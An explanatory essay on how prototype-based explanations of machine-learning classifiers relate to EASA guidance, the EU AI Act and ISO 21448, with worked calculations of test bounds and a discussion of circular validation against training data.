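The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It offers guidance for companies that want approval, but is not yet binding. Its use cases include detecting damage in X-ray images, which is similar to inspecting ceramic composites for aircraft engines.

The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application "produces its results". A search for similar training images doesn't meet this definition by itself, since it may return the same images regardless of what the network computed.

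In the paper, EASA first requires *learning assurance*, planned and systematic work to show that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. It treats explanation as impractical without that assurance. A developer therefore couldn't use good explanations to make up for weak evidence of performance.

Nine objectives cover explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators. The company has to identify who needs explanations and why (EXP-01 and EXP-02) and document methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). The system must indicate its confidence, monitor its inputs and outputs, and record data that can explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-04 to EXP-09).

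For EXP-03, EASA's examples of methods for image networks include saliency maps, simple local approximations of the model and "maximally activating inputs". These inputs are related to prototypes, since one way to find them is to search a set of images for the ones that produce the strongest response in part of the network. Prototypes themselves are not listed, but EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change, so the omission doesn't rule them out.

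The list comes from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report that EASA wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software. Cima and colleagues name prototype selection as a kind of explanation and describe it as showing a data point similar to the input, taken or derived from the development data. But they leave out models that are transparent by design, because they assume simpler models couldn't perform well enough for the applications they consider. That may be true of aircraft detection. In bird classification, however, ProtoPNet's prototype layer reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it, so the assumption needs testing for each task.

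EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present during operation. Without a user present, a comparison could help only engineers and investigators.

The binding rules are being developed separately. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that on 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. In its summary, EASA presents them as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation rules.

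Three articles of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) matter most for explanations. The first two belong to Chapter III, Section 2.

| Article | What it requires | How a comparison could help |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state, among other things, the system's accuracy. | It can help people interpret a single output. It can't supply the accuracy figures. |
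| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system. They need to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. | It may help with interpretation, but it may also increase reliance. |
| 86 | People whom certain high-risk decisions affect adversely can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | It can illustrate the main elements, if they really determined the decision. |

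None of the three mentions prototypes, examples or any other method of explanation. They specify what people must be able to understand or do, and a company can choose how to achieve it. For Article 14, the company would do well to test the display on its users, because in Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, participants' confidence rose with the prototypes but their accuracy didn't rise significantly.

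Article 86 could apply to someone whose bank refuses a loan, because the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A comparison with an earlier customer might make the decision easier to follow, but the bank would also have to state what part the classifier played. The bank could hardly show a real customer's finances, though a constructed reference case would avoid that problem.

Parliament and the member states postponed the main duties in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it too applies only to systems classed as high-risk.

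Explanations could most directly serve as pass-or-fail evidence under an industry standard, ISO 21448, which covers the intended functions of road vehicles. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts, and this analysis can become a validation criterion. A comparison with reference cases could contribute to the analysis if its faithfulness has been tested first.

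### Five claims and the evidence for each

Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether explanations help certification in general. The answer depends on the claim that someone wants to support.

| Claim | What a match contributes | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| This input resembles known cases. | Direct evidence, measured by the model's own distance | A limit on the distance, and tests that harmless changes such as compression don't alter it much |
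| The model used the right components. | Some evidence if the match is part of the decision, very little if someone computed it afterwards | Tests that change one component at a time and record the effect on the score |
| The class is correct. | Weak evidence, of a strength that varies with the data | A verdict obtained independently, such as a measurement or an expert's label |
| The error rate is below a bound. | Nothing | Enough independent tests under the conditions of use |
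| The system is safe in its setting. | Nothing by itself, though it can form part of a monitor | An analysis of what happens after an error, and tests of the whole system with its users |

For the second claim, an auditor can start by checking whether the display provides information about the model, since Cima and colleagues warn that some methods of explanation provide information only about the data. A simple check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers. If the same reference cases appear, the display doesn't provide information about the model.

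We can put a number on the third claim for two of the datasets that Prakken and Ratsma used. On the customers of a telephone company, they found a precedent without relevant differences for 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the incorrect ones. Suppose that 80% of the predictions are correct. After seeing such a precedent, we should raise the probability that a prediction is correct to

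$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.969}{0.80 \times 0.969 + 0.20 \times 0.935} = 0.806,$$

or less than one percentage point more than before. On the applications to a master's programme, where the gap between the two figures was wider, the probability rises to 0.847. A match can therefore be worth something, but a developer has to measure how much for each system, and that requires independently labelled cases.

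The fifth claim is also about the system around the classifier. The pedestrian detector of Gauerhof and colleagues is allowed to miss a person occasionally only because the next component can tolerate it. The same detector could be dangerous if a different component followed it.

### How many tests does a bound take?

The fourth claim is a matter of counting, and the reasoning about the detector tested on 30 wheelchair users works for any bound. A classifier with a true error rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent tests without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, that probability has to fall to one in twenty:

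$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Turned round, $n$ tests without an error bound the error rate at about $3/n$. If errors do occur, the number of tests goes up.

| Bound on the error rate | Tests with no error | Tests with one error | Tests with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
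| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

This calculation doesn't include the quality of the explanations. Two classifiers that both complete 30,000 tests without an error have the same bound, even if one displays perfect comparisons and the other displays nothing.

If an expert expects few errors after studying the comparisons, a Bayesian analysis could use that expectation as a prior estimate, and a favourable estimate reduces the number of tests needed. But someone would first have to show that classifiers with good comparisons have lower error rates, and by how much. The user studies don't show that. A mathematical proof is a better substitute for testing because it can cover infinitely many inputs at once, though the guarantees described earlier mostly establish that the class stays the same, not that it is correct.

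The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A video camera that takes 25 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 20 minutes, but if they all show the same street in the same weather, they are much closer to one test than to 30,000. Similarly, Peña Corredor and colleagues cut their ceramic patches from four specimens, so even a large number of patches might provide little evidence about a fifth specimen.

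The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a classifier, each on its own test set and each with an error rate exactly at the bound. The chance that at least one version passes without an error is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the company submits that version and doesn't mention the others, the 95% figure no longer holds. Cima and colleagues likewise say that developers have to control the reuse of a single test set carefully to keep the guarantee valid.

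An average can also hide a weak group. Suppose the factory welds two steels at three stations, by day and by night, which makes 12 combinations. If the 30,000 tests are spread evenly, each combination gets 2,500, and the bound for each is $3/2{,}500$, or 12 in 10,000. To show a bound of 1 in 10,000 for every combination, the factory would need 360,000 tests.

### Uses that don't depend on proving too much

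Comparison with reference cases is best supported as a way to find faults during development. PCX, for example, revealed images of tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class. Cima and colleagues treat the visualisations in their report as sanity checks for this purpose. Noisy patterns in a network's first layer may show that it needs more training, but clean patterns don't show that it is ready, and Cima and colleagues warn of a "false sense of trust". A certifier could ask for a list of the faults that the comparisons revealed, the changes the company made, and the results of new tests after each change, which would be more informative than a selection of convincing matches.

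A comparison can also warn people while the system is running. EASA's objective EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the company designed and tested the learned part. The distance to the nearest prototype and the outlier score from PCX could both serve as signals, but neither is sufficient. The company states the conditions in terms such as brightness or physical distance, and a photograph that is too dark to meet them can still lie close to a prototype. The monitor should therefore measure the stated conditions directly where it can.

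If the system refuses inputs that match badly, its remaining answers may well be more accurate, but the bound must then be based on tests of those answers alone. With a monitor that refuses one input in five, 30,000 accepted tests take about 37,500 inputs. The company also has to set the threshold before the tests begin, because adjusting it until the errors disappear has the same flaw as trying 20 versions and submitting the best.

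After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Under EXP-09, EASA expects records sufficient to reproduce the sequence of inputs and outputs and the interaction with the user. Records from normal operation should also show the nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour. The difference between an input and its reference type is a "deviation" in another sense, but it can help to investigate deviations from expected behaviour. If a camera had been passing welds with steadily higher beads for a week, the recorded heights would show when the trend began.

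Investigators need a record of the input, all the scores, and the versions of the network and prototypes that were in use. The picture that the operator saw isn't enough, because the company may have since retrained the network or replaced its prototypes, so the same photograph might now produce a different comparison. With the full record, investigators can also compute comparisons that the operator never saw, such as the match with the second most likely class.

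Finally, reference cases can help show whether the tests cover the intended conditions. An engineer can count how many test inputs lie nearest to each reference case. A reference case with no test inputs near it points to a gap, and so does a group of test inputs that match no reference case well. The count is useful only if the reference cases represent the intended conditions, which depends on where they came from.

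### Approving a system against its own training data

Suppose the weld factory gives the certifier this argument. The classifier learned from photographs of welds that inspectors had passed or rejected, and the reference type summarises the passed ones. In a trial, nearly every weld that the classifier accepted was close to the reference type, so the classifier accepts good welds.

The argument is circular because the classifier and the standard come from the same photographs and the same verdicts. Some defects, such as incomplete fusion deep inside the joint, may leave no trace on the surface. If the inspectors couldn't see a defect, they passed welds that had it. The network then learned to accept those welds, and the reference type includes them, so a new weld with the same defect matches the reference type closely. The trial shows only that the classifier agrees with its training data.

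Coverage can go wrong in the same way. If the factory makes three kinds of joint and the training photographs show only two, the prototypes will represent only those two. A report that every prototype has hundreds of tests near it would be true, but the third kind would be missing from the model, the prototypes and the report. Someone with a list of the factory's products would notice the omission at once.

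Training data can serve as a reference for some purposes without circularity. For example, we have to compare an input with the training data to find out whether it is unlike anything the network was trained on. The comparison becomes circular when we use it to show that the training data were right or complete.

At least one of the standards has to come from elsewhere to break the circle. EASA would have the company define the operational design domain and use it to select the data, which provides a list of conditions to check the data against. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, there is also an independent check of whether the data match the requirements and represent them completely. For the welds, the factory could cut open a random sample of accepted joints and examine the fusion directly, so that the verdicts don't depend on what the inspectors could see.

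Independent testing is harder when a category is defined only by examples. Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian, so even an independent test set relies on people's judgements about examples. Still, if different people collect the photographs in different cities and label them without seeing the classifier's answers, they are less likely to repeat the omissions in the original examples. The company must also keep these test cases out of development. If engineers retrain the classifier on the cases it got wrong, those cases become training data, and the next approval needs new ones.
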